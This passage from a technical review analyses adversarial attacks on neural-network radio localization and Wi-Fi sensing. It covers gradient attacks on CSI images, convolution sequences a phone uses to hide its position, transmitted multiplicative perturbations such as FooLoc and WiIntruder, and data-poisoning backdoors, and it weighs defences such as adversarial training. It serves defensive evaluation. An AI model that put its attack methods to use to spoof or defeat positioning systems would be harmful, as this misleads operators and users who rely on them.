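The first network has five convolutional layers and a final dense layer with three outputs, one per coordinate. The second replaces the last convolution with a neural ODE block, named after the ordinary differential equation it solves. ResNet-18 changes its features in separate steps, whereas a neural ODE changes them continuously:

dh/dt = f_w(h(t), t)

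Here h(t) is the set of features at time t, and training determines the weights w of the function f_w. A numerical solver starts from the image's features at t = 0 and calculates their values at a later time T. The network uses these values to estimate the position.

Two solutions of such an equation can't cross, so with a single feature, an input that starts between two others stays between them. This is one reason to hope for robustness. But the distance between solutions can still grow. If dh/dt = 2h, two inputs that start 0.01 apart are 0.074 apart at t = 1.

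### How the attack moves the estimate

Boora and colleagues attacked both networks with FGSM, PGD and MIM. They don't name the loss function, but the usual choice for coordinates is the squared distance between the estimate f(x) and the true position y. Its gradient is

∇ₓ‖f(x) − y‖² = 2 Jᵀ(f(x) − y)

where J describes how each coordinate responds to each pixel. The attack therefore starts by pushing the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. If the clean estimate is seven centimetres too far north, the first step pushes it north. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny initial error produces as large a perturbation as a big one. The network may be more sensitive in another direction, however, and an attacker could look for it by aiming at several false positions in turn.

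Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large error. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization* (Zhao, Wang and Mao, 2023) uses the same two scenes and gives pixel values of up to 0.457 outdoors and 0.0162 indoors. If raising any one pixel by 0.0162 moved an indoor estimate by 0.36 metres, and the network were roughly linear, then changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.001 each in the most harmful direction would move the estimate by about 23 metres.

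The attack edits the finished image, which the base station produces, so the attacker would need access to the operator's equipment. Getting that access is harder than getting malware onto a phone. The formulas allow FGSM to lower dark pixels below zero, although the pixels are absolute values and can't be negative. The operator could detect such an image immediately. An attacker could avoid this by setting negative pixels to zero, but would lose part of the perturbation.

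### Errors larger than the room

The table shows root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. The outdoor attack is MIM with ε = 0.05, and the indoor attack is PGD. The indoor value of ε is unclear because Boora and colleagues describe it as increasing "from 0.005 to 0.001", presumably a misprint.

| Scene and network | Undefended, under attack | Adversarially trained, under attack |
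|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, convolutional | 197.59 m | 20.138 m |
| Outdoors, neural ODE | 127.99 m | 15.38 m |
| Indoors, convolutional | 22.45 m | 3.80 m |
| Indoors, neural ODE | 8.47 m | 1.06 m |

Adversarial training reduces the error by 83% to 90%. The neural ODE does better than the convolutional network in every comparison.

The undefended convolutional network's indoor error of 22.45 metres is more than twice the length of the conference room. The simulated scene also includes hallways, but the phones occupy only a small part of it. Zhao and colleagues give coordinates that span 1.2 by 5.5 metres indoors and 36 by 220 metres outdoors, and the data Boora and colleagues describe fit the same areas. Any estimate inside the indoor strip would be off by at most 5.6 metres, the length of its diagonal, so both undefended networks must have placed many phones outside the strip.

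The same is true of the convolutional network outdoors. Even if every estimate landed in the corner farthest from the phone, the error would be about 170 metres for phones spread evenly over the area.

A system that ignored the signal and always answered with the centre of the area would have a root-mean-square error of about 64 metres outdoors and 1.6 metres indoors. Outdoors, both adversarially trained networks do much better than this baseline. Indoors, even after adversarial training, the convolutional network's error is more than twice the baseline, and the neural ODE's is only about a third below it.

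The true distances may be even larger than the figures in the table. In one of Zhao and colleagues' attacks, the network places indoor phones at (0, 0), about 28 metres from their true positions, but the reported error is about 20 metres. That is 28 divided by √2, which is what averaging the squared errors of the two coordinates, instead of adding them, would give. If Boora and colleagues did the same with three coordinates, the true distances are √3 times the figures in the table. The defended neural ODE would then be off by 1.84 metres indoors, slightly worse than always predicting the centre.

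Boora and colleagues show one indoor image on which the undefended convolutional network's error rises from 0.07 metres on clean input to 3.97 metres under FGSM with ε = 0.01. The defended errors indoors are about 15 times that clean error for the neural ODE and 54 times for the convolutional network. A single image is a weak baseline, but Hejazi and colleagues trained a very similar convolutional network on the same scenes and measured average clean errors of 0.05 metres indoors and 0.19 metres outdoors. The defended outdoor errors are also three to four times the 4.9 metres typical of a smartphone using satellite positioning under an open sky.

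The text gives no average clean error for the adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training itself may have caused some of the remaining error. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network had an error of about 0.95 metres indoors without any attack after only ten passes through the data, whereas Hejazi and colleagues trained their network for 200. Clean accuracy depends a lot on how a network is trained.

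### Limiting or checking the output

Clipping the coordinates to the surveyed area is the simplest way to limit the error. Indoors, this would cap the error at 5.6 metres, but the operator still wouldn't know where in the area the phone was. Keeping estimates within the area also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. When Hejazi and colleagues removed the strongest path from the indoor images, their coordinate-output network was off by 0.93 metres, while a second system, which stayed within the area by choosing a grid cell and averaging nearby surveyed positions, was off by about 2 metres.

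*DyLoc* includes a check that might be more useful. The system compares the measured image with stored images from places near the estimated position, and flags the measurement if none is similar enough. An adversarial image still looks much like one from the phone's true location, so it should match poorly with images from a false position many metres away. An estimate far outside the surveyed area would have no stored images nearby.

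Hejazi and colleagues designed the check for moving objects that block or reflect signals, and did not test it against an attacker. When the check flags an image, *DyLoc* uses the previous ten images to predict what it should look like, then combines this prediction with stored images from near the last known position. Outdoors, with the strongest path removed, this kept the error to at most 1.71 metres over ten measurements, compared with about 25 metres for the convolutional network alone. An attacker who knew about the check could aim for a false position whose images resemble those from the true position. The check would still provide some protection by limiting the attacker's choice of positions.

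### What the adversarial training covered

Boora and colleagues trained on a mix of clean images and adversarial images produced with FGSM, PGD and MIM, then tested against the same three methods. They don't state the training budget or report how a network trained on one attack performs against another.

The printed formulas make it harder to tell which perturbations the training covered. In them, PGD divides the gradient by its L2 norm and takes N steps of length ε/N, so the whole perturbation has a length of at most ε. An FGSM perturbation on a 32 × 32 image has a length of 32ε. If the program follows these formulas, PGD training covers much smaller changes than FGSM training with the same ε. The program may well use the gradient's signs instead, because such a short PGD perturbation could hardly have caused an error of 22.45 metres when a much longer FGSM perturbation moved the example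 above by only about 4 metres.

It is also unclear whether training generated new adversarial examples as the network changed. The paper says the researchers "collected" examples and added them to the training dataset, which sounds like a fixed set made once against the undefended network. A network trained on a fixed set can remain just as vulnerable to examples newly generated against it.

It is also unclear whether the researchers recalculated the test perturbations for each defended network. If they did, the errors in the table measure each network's resistance to a white-box attack. If they reused perturbations made for the undefended network, the errors only show how well that attack transfers, and a new attack could cause larger errors.

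All three attacks also rely on gradients, which may have favoured the neural ODE. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, attribute the robustness of such networks mainly to gradient masking by solvers that adjust their step size. In their experiments, the masking did not stop the Carlini-Wagner attack or SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs instead of using its gradients. Boora and colleagues don't specify their solver, so it is unclear whether this applies to their network.

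One of their results could have the same explanation. Under indoor FGSM with ε = 0.001, the error was 3.5 metres for a network with one ODE block and 1.1 metres for a network with four. Adversarial training reduced these errors to 0.94 and 0.83 metres. The extra blocks alone therefore helped almost as much as the training, either because they made the network more stable or because they made its gradients less useful to FGSM. Running SPSA on both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

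Adversarial training also depends on the original training data being trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues attacked the data instead, adding a small number of images with a false position and a hidden trigger, such as one slightly brighter pixel. The trained network worked normally on most images but output the false position when the trigger was present. Indoors, a trigger of 0.005 was enough when the poisoned images equalled 1% of the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defence against this attack.

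### Sec5GLoc: robustness from the network's design

*Sec5GLoc* also outputs coordinates directly, but it combines measurements from eight receivers, called anchors, in a 1,200-square-metre warehouse. The input from each anchor is a channel impulse response, which shows how much of the signal arrives at each delay. The system processes it in four steps:

1. The same small convolutional network extracts features from each anchor's response.
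2. The system adds the anchor's known position and the signal's arrival time relative to a reference anchor.
3. An attention mechanism gives each anchor a weight, with the weights summing to one, and combines the features accordingly.
4. A final network converts the result into two coordinates.

The attention mechanism can give less weight to an anchor's signal if it doesn't fit the others. Alla and Loscri, who developed the system, did not use adversarial training because they found physical attacks too complex to model. They did include difficult genuine signals in the training data, such as those with no direct path.

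The tests used three disturbances, each applied to the anchor with the highest weight. The spoofing test added a false early peak to the recorded response, half as strong as the main peak and timed as if the phone were 5 metres closer to that anchor. The second test added random noise, and the third removed the anchor entirely. None of these attacks appeared in training.

| Condition | Mean error | Error not exceeded in 90% of cases |
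|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.58 m | 1.19 m |
| False early peak | 0.81 m | – |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | – | 1.72 m |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 | – | 1.86 m |
| Anchor removed | 0.93 m | – |

Removing the anchor, as an attacker could do by jamming it, increases the error more than spoofing it does. The network must therefore still get useful information from the spoofed signal, in which the genuine peak is twice as strong as the false one.

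The evidence that attention provides the protection is ambiguous. Alla and Loscri report that the mean error of a version without attention "jumped by about 1.38 m" under spoofing, but that version already had an error of 1.37 metres without an attack. If the error rose by 1.38 metres, attention helped a great deal, but if it rose to 1.38 metres, spoofing barely affected the version without attention.

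The false peak also conflicts with the paper's threat model, which rules out false signals that arrive before the direct one. A device that records and repeats the phone's signal can't make its copy arrive before the direct signal. To produce this peak, an attacker would have to know the signal in advance and transmit it about 17 nanoseconds early.

These disturbances also don't use the network's gradients to find the most harmful change. An attacker needs some knowledge of the system to target the anchor with the highest weight, but one with full knowledge could also shape the signal to keep that weight high. Alla and Loscri warn that an attacker who knows the model could alter several anchors' signals in a geometrically consistent way, and that stopping this would probably require adversarial training or a separate detector.

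## Training on random distortions and testing against a gradient attack

Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues trained a positioning network on randomly distorted signals, then tested it against an attack that uses the network's gradient. They call this adversarial training, although none of the training signals were adversarial examples in the usual sense. Goswami and colleagues also trained on random distortions, but they tested their networks only on distortions of the same kind. A gradient attack is a much harder test because its distortions are chosen to mislead the network.

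The attacker here is a phone's owner who doesn't want a network operator to locate the phone. The operator is the defender.

### An artificial echo

The phone can't edit the channel state information (CSI) that the operator's receiver measures, so it alters its own transmission. It convolves the signal with a short sequence p̄ of complex numbers. In other words, it sends several copies of the signal on top of one another, each one sample later than the last and scaled by one entry of the sequence. To the receiver, these copies look like reflections off walls. If h_w is the true channel on subcarrier w, the receiver measures

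c_w = h_w · p_w

where p_w is the value of the sequence's Fourier transform at that subcarrier.

Communication still works because the phone applies the same distortion to the training symbols and the data throughout the packet. The receiver divides the data by c_w, which removes the channel and the distortion together. The sequence must be short, because the real and artificial echoes together have to fit inside the guard interval that begins each transmitted symbol and absorbs late echoes. If the phone chose every p_w freely, the sequence would usually be far too long.

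The sequence also has unit power, so the phone transmits no more strongly than usual. Take the sequence (1/√2, 1/√2), which sends two equally strong copies one sample apart. It changes the power on each subcarrier by a factor of

|p_w|² = 1 + cos ω

where ω runs from 0 to 2π across the band. Some subcarriers double in power and others almost disappear. Yet on a channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels throughout, the theoretical data rate falls only from 3.46 to 2.96 bits per subcarrier. In Huang and colleagues' indoor measurements, sequences of length 8 reduced the rate from about 3.27 to 3 bits and caused position errors of over 50 centimetres. A user would hardly notice the slower connection.

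As the example shows, fixing the power, unlike setting a budget ε on the input, does not keep the change to the CSI small. A longer sequence gives the attacker more freedom, since setting the extra entries to zero gives any shorter sequence. A sequence of length 1 can only rotate the phase of the whole signal, which does not change the network's input, so the results for length 1 equal the clean results.

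### Four ways to choose the sequence

| Attack | What the phone needs | How it chooses the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The operator's network and the measured CSI | Gradient search on that network |
| Transfer | A substitute network and the measured CSI | The same search on the substitute |
| Pool | A stored list of sequences | Random choice from sequences computed for other locations |
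| Random | Nothing | Random amplitudes and phases, scaled to unit power |

The white-box attack looks for the sequence that moves the estimate as far as possible:

max over p̄ of ‖x̂ − P(F(Ĥ[p̄]))‖², with ‖p̄‖ = 1

Ĥ[p̄] is the distorted CSI, F turns it into the network's input, P is the network, and x̂ is the network's estimate without distortion. After each step along the gradient, the attacker scales the sequence back to unit power. An optional term in the objective rewards sequences that preserve the data rate.

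For the outdoor transfer attack, Huang and colleagues trained the substitute model on channels simulated with the real base station's position, frequency and bandwidth. Indoors, they trained it on signals received by a second access point on the opposite side of the room. If both directions use the same frequency, the phone can estimate the measured CSI from the signals it receives.

### Errors without a defence

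The outdoor data consist of 22,128 measurements from a suburban area, made with a 64-antenna array on a high building. The 50,000 indoor measurements come from a robot that drove around a small area of a laboratory, in clear view of a four-antenna access point. In both cases, a network with five dense layers assigns a probability to each point on a grid, which is 30 × 30 outdoors and 22 × 22 indoors. The system then averages the grid points, weighted by their probabilities.

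| Measurement | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, clean | about 23 m | about 8 cm |
| Median error, clean | about 4 m | about 4 cm |
| Mean error, random attack | – | over 63 cm |
| Median error, random attack | – | over 54 cm |

Outdoors, the mean error is much larger than the median even without an attack, which indicates that the network makes some very large mistakes on clean inputs. GPS supplied the reference positions there, and its own error may well be as large as the four-metre median.

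The white-box attack caused the largest errors at both sites. Indoors, it increased the error by only 5 to 6 centimetres more than the random attack did, and the transfer and pool attacks increased it by 2 to 3 centimetres more. Huang and colleagues show most of the outdoor errors under attack only as curves. The transfer and pool attacks were again only marginally more effective than random sequences there, but attacks without full knowledge of the network could still cause errors of more than 90 metres.

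The indoor error stops growing at about length 8. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the grid, but the grid allows much larger errors. If phones were spread evenly over the 4.2 by 2.9 metre area, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 1.37 metres, twice the error under the white-box attack. So the network extracts useful information from the signal even under the strongest attack.

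The limit more likely comes from the attack itself. The phone transmits from one antenna, so it multiplies the CSI at all the receiving antennas by the same p_w. The distortion therefore preserves differences between the antennas, which depend on the direction the signal came from. Huang and colleagues' outdoor maps fit this explanation because the estimates under white-box attack still follow the phones' true positions on a large scale.

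### What random training changes

During training, the program draws a random sequence for each example, distorts the measured CSI with it, and keeps the correct position as the label. The network learns to minimise

E[ L(θ, Ĥ[p̄], y) ]

where the average covers both the data and the random sequences. Mądry and colleagues' objective has a maximum over the permitted perturbations in place of the average over sequences. A network can do well on average and still fail badly on a few rare sequences, and a white-box attacker looks for exactly those.

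Random training is simple and needs no gradient search for each batch. Huang and colleagues also call it universal, because the operator doesn't have to guess which attack the phone will use, though the operator must still assume that the phone will distort its signal by convolution from a single antenna.

They ran the white-box attack on networks with and without this training, and the networks with it resisted the attack better as the sequences grew longer. This held at both sites and for both input features. They show the errors under attack only as curves, and call the improvement in robustness "often significantly" large. The networks with this training were less accurate on clean signals.

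The operator must have trained on sequences longer than 1, because sequences of length 1 don't change the network's input and so could not have reduced its clean accuracy. Longer sequences spread the power over several entries. With amplitudes drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the strongest of eight entries typically carries about 30% of the power, whereas in an undistorted signal a single entry carries all of it. Because the program distorts every training example, the training data hardly ever includes anything close to a clean signal.

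Some of the lost accuracy might therefore be easy to recover. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered inputs equal weight in the loss function, and an operator could do the same here. Huang and colleagues think better adversarial training might avoid the drop in accuracy. They leave this to future work, along with training on gradient-built sequences, so it is unknown whether such sequences would protect the network better than random ones do.

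### Why random distortions are useful here

Experiments on photographs give little reason to expect this method to work. Training with random noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier almost no resistance to FGSM. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, when inputs have very many dimensions, the marginal gain in robustness from such training does not seem worth the loss of accuracy. It suggests that reducing the number of dimensions first may be necessary to make the training useful.

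The phone's transmitter imposes a reduction of this kind. The network's input has 3,570 values indoors, but the attacker controls only the sequence's eight complex numbers, which amount to 16 real numbers. For a linear score with an L2 budget, a random perturbation in n dimensions typically has about 1/√n of the effect of the worst one, or a quarter for 16 dimensions and a sixtieth for 3,570. Random sequences therefore come much closer to the worst-case effect than random noise on the finished input would.

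Yet the indoor random attack is even stronger than the linear calculation predicts. It adds about 55 centimetres to the clean error, roughly 90% of the 60 or so that the white-box attack adds. The calculation fails because these distortions are large. Almost any sequence of length 8 makes the CSI very different from anything in the original training data, which is all an undefended network has been trained on.

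The indoor experiment is therefore a fairly mild test of an unseen attack. The white-box attack chooses its sequences in a new way, but they did barely more damage to the undefended network than the sequences used in training. Full knowledge of the network appears to give the attacker a larger advantage outdoors, so the improvement there is better evidence that training on random distortions helps against deliberately chosen sequences.

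Training could also widen the gap between the two attacks. If the network learns to handle typical sequences but not some unusual ones, the random attack would become nearly harmless while the white-box attack remained effective. The comparison of defended and undefended networks covers only the white-box attack. Running the random attack on the defended networks would show how much damage comes from searching for a harmful sequence.

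The gradient search may miss harmful sequences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the most harmful sequence, and that other optimisation methods might find worse distortions. For short sequences, an operator could check this without gradients. Apart from the common phase, a unit-power sequence of length 2 has only two adjustable quantities: how the power divides between the two copies and the phase difference between them. The operator could try every combination on a fine grid, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations and shifts. If the grid search found a much larger error than the gradient attack did, this would show that the attack had overestimated the network's robustness.

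### The choice of input feature

To compute the network's inputs, the system first converts each antenna's CSI from frequencies to delays, which shows how much signal arrives at each moment. Feature 1 is the autocorrelation of this result, which compares it with shifted copies of itself across both antennas and delays. Feature 2 keeps the absolute values and discards the phases.

| Site | More accurate on clean signals | More robust to the white-box attack |
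|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Feature 2, slightly | Feature 1 |
| Indoors | Feature 1 | Feature 2, after random training |

At each site, the less accurate feature was the more robust one, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With only two features and two sites, this could easily be a coincidence. The results do show that an operator can't rely on tests at one site to choose the more robust feature for another.

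How the features are computed explains part of the outdoor result. The Fourier transform of an autocorrelation is a squared magnitude, so the phone's sequence affects Feature 1 only through |p_w|², and the phase of p_w has no effect. For example, the sequence (0, 1) delays the signal by one sample, which leaves Feature 1 essentially unchanged but moves every entry of Feature 2 to the next delay. At the outdoor bandwidth of 20 MHz, the signal then seems to have travelled about 15 metres further.

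Feature 1 and the indoor data come from the earlier paper *CSI-Based Multi-Antenna and Multi-Point Indoor Positioning Using Probability Fusion*, which located devices with unsynchronised access points. Insensitivity to delay is useful there even without an attack. By the same argument, Feature 1 should be more robust indoors too, but after random training it was not. The attack may have been worse at finding harmful sequences for Feature 2, or the network may have learned to handle that feature's distortions more easily.

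### Removing the distortion by calculation

An operator with several antennas may not need to train against these sequences at all. If two antennas have channels h₁ and h₂ on a subcarrier, the receiver measures c₁ = h₁p and c₂ = h₂p. Dividing one by the other gives

c₁ / c₂ = h₁ / h₂

The ratio no longer contains the phone's distortion, whatever sequence the phone used. Noise makes the ratio unreliable on subcarriers where p is close to zero, but a short sequence leaves most subcarriers usable.

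In *CSI Obfuscation*, Stephan, Euchner and ten Brink (2025) build on a related idea, blind multichannel identification, to extract channel features that do not depend on the transmitted signal. They conclude that convolution with a random sequence hides a single-antenna phone only from receivers that also have a single antenna. They tested their method on real measurements with fingerprinting, triangulation, and channel charting, which arranges CSI measurements into a map by similarity.

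Using features that cancel the distortion has a clear advantage over random training because it covers random and gradient-built sequences equally. This also suggests that Huang and colleagues' white-box attack is weaker against a well-designed receiver than against the networks they tested, which had 64 and four antennas available but did not use such features.

A phone with several antennas can distort its signal differently in different directions. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a possible improvement but warn that it could reduce the quality of the connection. Li and Mitra (2025), in *Delay-Angle Information Spoofing for Channel State Information-Free Location-Privacy Enhancement*, design a transmission that shifts the delays and angles an eavesdropper measures. A legitimate receiver gets the size of the shifts over a secure link and can undo them. Unlike the white-box attack, this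 needs no CSI at the transmitter. *Privacy-Preserving Localization via Transmit Antenna Selection and Permutation* (2026) describes other schemes in which the transmitter switches between antennas on a secret schedule. Training only on random single-antenna sequences does not expose an operator's network to distortions like these, and Huang and colleagues' results don't show how well it would locate a phone that used them.

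### How much the user can hide

Huang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their attacks. The white-box attack needs the operator's complete positioning system and the measured CSI, both of which are hard for a phone's owner to obtain. None of the attacks can hide that the phone is near the base station it is connected to, and that connection reveals the phone's position more precisely as operators install stations closer together. Cameras or radar could also reveal the position without using the phone's signal.

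They also speculate that a system combining CSI from several receivers would be harder to mislead, because a single sequence would have to work at all of them. But in *Passive Device-Free Multi-Point CSI Localization*, random distortion at the transmitter prevented localization even with several receivers. That system locates a person who carries no device by how their body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. The body's effect on the signal is probably much easier to hide than the transmitter's position, so the result may not apply to phones.

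## Attacks sent through the radio channel

Most of the attackers so far have edited the network's input directly. An attacker with just a radio can change the channel state information (CSI) only through what they transmit, which limits the perturbations they can make.

### Factors instead of added numbers

The receiver computes the CSI by dividing the training symbol it receives by the one it expects. Suppose the sender secretly scales the symbol sₖ on subcarrier k by a factor γₖ. Receiving antenna n, whose true channel is hₙₖ, then measures

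ĥₙₖ = hₙₖ γₖ sₖ / sₖ = γₖ hₙₖ

This attack multiplies the channel, whereas FGSM adds a number to each input value. The phone in Huang and colleagues' study also multiplies the channel, using factors from a short convolution sequence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, checked the formula with two programmable radios. On one subcarrier, they measured amplitudes of 1.19 with no change, 0.65 with a factor of 0.5, 2.35 with a factor of 2 and 3.59 with a factor of 3, which is close to proportional.

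The sender has less freedom than malware that edits the input, because it can only multiply the amplitude on each subcarrier by a factor. Where the channel is weak, a factor of 1.1 changes the amplitude by only a small amount. The factor on each subcarrier is also the same for all receiving antennas. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the access point measures 56 subcarriers on two antennas, so the network receives 112 amplitudes but the attacker controls only 56 factors.

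A linear score shows what sharing the factors costs the attacker. Let xₙₖ be the amplitude at antenna n on subcarrier k, and wₙₖ its weight. If every factor must stay within δ of 1, the largest change the attacker can cause is

δ · Σₖ |Σₙ wₙₖ xₙₖ|

An additive attack with an L∞ budget of ε can change the score by up to ε · Σₖ Σₙ |wₙₖ|. In the multiplicative radio attack, the antennas' contributions can cancel before the absolute value is taken. For example, if the score depends on the difference between two antennas that receive equally strong signals, the radio attack doesn't change the score, but the additive attack can still change it by the full amount.

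The attacker also has to choose the factors without knowing exactly what the receiver will measure. Noise and moving people change the CSI from one packet to the next, so Xiao et al. and Li et al. both look for a single set of factors that works on many recorded measurements. An attacker who sends the packet doesn't have to worry about timing, because the factors are part of the packet.

Signal power also constrains the attack. In simulations by Li and colleagues, scaling the training symbols down caused more packet errors, which might alert the user. They therefore kept the scaling factors between 0.5 and 3, and packet loss rose only from 14.24% to 16.23% during the attack.

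Li and colleagues consider an attacker who has compromised an access point and wants a sensing network to report a chosen activity or user. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time for activities and 98.63% for users when applied to the data digitally, and 90.47% and 83.83% when transmitted. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) also finds that physical constraints make attacks significantly less successful, though most of the transmitted attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments still worked. They suggest detecting the attack by its effect on the CSI's phase, but did not test adversarial training.

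### Does additive training cover a change of 15%?

Adversarial training under the L∞ norm covers every perturbation that changes each input value by at most ε. A radio attack that multiplies an amplitude x by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ changes it by at most δx. If the system divides all amplitudes by a fixed constant so that the inputs run from 0 to 1, the attack changes no input by more than δ. Training with ε = δ then covers every such attack in principle.

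This is no longer true if the system rescales each new measurement to that measurement's own range. In one example, an access point has two antennas and three subcarriers, and an attacker uses the factors 1.15, 1 and 0.85. The last two columns show the largest change to any input value under each kind of scaling.

| Antenna | Amplitudes before | Amplitudes after | Change if divided by 50 | Change if rescaled to the antenna's own range |
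|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 44, 50 | 46, 44, 42.5 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 20 | 11.5, 30, 17 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Rescaling turns the smallest amplitude into 0 and the largest into 1. Antenna 1's amplitudes are so close together that the attack reverses their order, which changes the antenna's inputs from (0, 0.4, 1) to (1, 0.43, 0). No sensible additive budget allows this change, because it requires a budget of 1, which would let the attacker replace the whole fingerprint.

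Xiao and colleagues' networks normalise their inputs to between 0 and 1 "along the antenna dimension". If this means that each antenna's values are scaled by their own range, a 15% limit at the transmitter could correspond to a much larger ε at the network's input. Developers would need to measure the corresponding ε in their own system before relying on additive training.

Additive training also prepares the network for perturbations that raise a subcarrier at one receiving antenna and lower it at the other, which a sender with a single antenna can't produce by scaling its symbols. If those perturbations make the fingerprints of neighbouring spots look alike, the network may lose clean accuracy without becoming more robust to this attacker.

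The developer could avoid both problems by applying the factors during training, before any rescaling. The set S in Mądry and colleagues' objective would then contain all sets of factors within δ of 1. A one-step training attack would choose

γₖ = 1 + δ · sign(Σₙ xₙₖ gₙₖ)

where gₙₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the amplitude xₙₖ. The sum is there because one factor affects every antenna.

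Li and colleagues adapted FGSM to radio attacks, although Xiao and colleagues call it inapplicable because it is additive. In a test with five volunteers, the adapted FGSM made the network report the attacker's chosen activity 64.08% of the time, compared with 93.45% for their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Training with one-step attacks would therefore probably miss many harmful sets of factors, and a developer would do better to use several steps.

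### FooLoc in a meeting room and a corridor

Xiao and colleagues' attack, FooLoc, keeps every factor between 0.85 and 1.15. It also penalises large differences between neighbouring subcarriers, so that the altered CSI keeps roughly its original shape. The attacker uses the access point's broadcasts to calculate one set of factors for each place.

Xiao and colleagues attacked two networks that output coordinates, one fully connected and the other convolutional. For the offline experiment, they recorded CSI with two commercial Wi-Fi routers in a 12 by 18 metre meeting room, then multiplied the recordings by the factors on a computer. Only the online experiment shows that the attack works over the air. In it, a programmable radio in a corridor transmitted the altered signals to another one acting as the access point.

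| | Meeting room, offline | Corridor, online |
|---|---|---|
| Training spots | 40, spaced 1.5 m apart | 10, spaced 0.6 m apart |
| Largest miss that counts as a targeted success | 0.75 m | 0.3 m |
| Targeted success | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Untargeted success | 93.4% | 99.5% |

An untargeted attack counts as successful if the error exceeds a threshold of half the distance between training spots plus the network's 90th-percentile error without an attack. The two experiments had similar success rates, but their rooms, radios and thresholds all differ, so the results don't show that attacks remain as effective when transmitted.

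In the meeting room, the untargeted attack raised the median error from 0.60 to 3.30 metres for the fully connected network and from 0.54 to 3.45 metres for the convolutional one. If the 40 training spots formed a five-by-eight grid, this is little better than ignoring the signal and always answering with the centre, which would give a median error of about 3.75 metres.

The targeted attack moved the estimates less, with median errors of 1.48 and 1.28 metres, because most of its targets were close to the device. An error of this size could still get a device through a geofence if the device is just outside the boundary.

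Xiao and colleagues calculate the perturbation's strength from the L2 norms of the perturbation and the CSI. It was about −18 decibels, so the perturbation's norm was about 10^(−18/20), or 12.6%, of the CSI's. The limit of 15% on each factor allows at most −16.5 decibels. FooLoc thus used most of the perturbation strength it was allowed, and a tighter limit might well have reduced its success.

Random factors were much less effective. Xiao and colleagues compared them with a black-box version of FooLoc, in which the attacker calculates the factors on one network and uses them against the other. The black-box attack was less successful than the white-box attack, but random factors needed a limit of 45% to match the black-box attack on one network, and at that limit they still did worse on the other.

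The choice of factors matters more with a budget this small than it did with Huang and colleagues' large distortions, and training on random factors would probably work much less well than training on the worst ones.

Xiao and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network or any other defence. FooLoc's success rates apply only to undefended networks, so they are not evidence for or against adversarial training as a defence against radio attacks. A straightforward test would be to train one network on additive perturbations and another on multiplicative factors, then recalculate FooLoc's factors for each network and transmit them.

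### An attacker with a separate transmitter

An attacker who doesn't control the sender can transmit at the same time as a legitimate device. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, built such an attack, called WiIntruder. If h is the channel from the legitimate sender, h_E the channel from the attacker and d the attacker's perturbation, the receiver measures

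ĥ = h + h_E · d

This attack does add to the CSI, but the perturbation first passes through its own channel, h_E, which the attacker has to estimate from signals exchanged with the receiver. The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the legitimate packet will arrive. A timing error of Δt shifts the perturbation's phase by 2πfΔt at frequency f, so an error of only 50 nanoseconds shifts the phase at one end of a 20 MHz channel by a full cycle relative to the other.

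Cao and colleagues allow for this by testing candidate perturbations under different phase shifts and channel conditions. The attack was weaker without this step, but their wording makes it unclear by how much. Interference from a separate transmitter can also corrupt the data in a packet, a criticism Li and colleagues make of several earlier attacks, including RAFA, a radio attack on Wi-Fi localization.

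WiIntruder's targets included a network that identifies which of eight positions a person is in from how their body disturbs the radio signals. Cao and colleagues designed the perturbation using networks for gestures, breathing and user authentication, but not the localization network or its data. The perturbation still reduced localization accuracy by 78.4%, which appears to mean percentage points. If so, accuracy under attack was at most 21.6%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

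They also tested a defence they call adversarial training. They put all altered signals into a new class, "perturbation", and retrained the networks to recognise it, whereas the method described so far gives each altered signal its correct label. The retrained networks detected more than 97% of the perturbations in both rooms. Retraining took about 40 minutes longer than ordinary training.

Detection lets an operator ignore a flagged position, but it doesn't reveal where the person is, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt localization still succeeds. Cao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. If the network flagged 5% of genuine signals, most of its alarms would be false, since attacks are presumably rare.

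The test also used perturbations from the same source as the training, WiIntruder. An attacker who knew about the new class could look for a perturbation that causes a wrong position without being assigned to that class. WiIntruder already varies its perturbations to avoid detection, but Cao and colleagues did not recalculate them against the retrained networks.

### Defence results from edited data

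Two studies of Wi-Fi sensing use more conventional defences against an attacker who edits the data. They compare several attacks but don't show how the defences perform against transmitted signals.

In *SecureSense*, Yang, Zou and Xie (2022) studied networks that recognise human activities from CSI amplitudes. They found that ordinary adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples to the training data, brought only a marginal improvement. One reason they give is that the loss on adversarial examples conflicts with the loss on clean data, which makes the network hard to train.

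SecureSense trains the network to give consistent answers when a recording is altered. The training program creates several altered versions of each recording with FGSM and random noise. It averages the network's output probabilities over the original and the altered versions, then penalises each output for differing from this average. It compares only the output for the original recording directly with the correct label.

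Yang and colleagues report that this significantly improves accuracy under FGSM, random noise and a combination of the two, including at strengths not used in training. This is some evidence of protection against an unseen budget. However, the attack methods were the same as in training, and none of them multiplied the channel.

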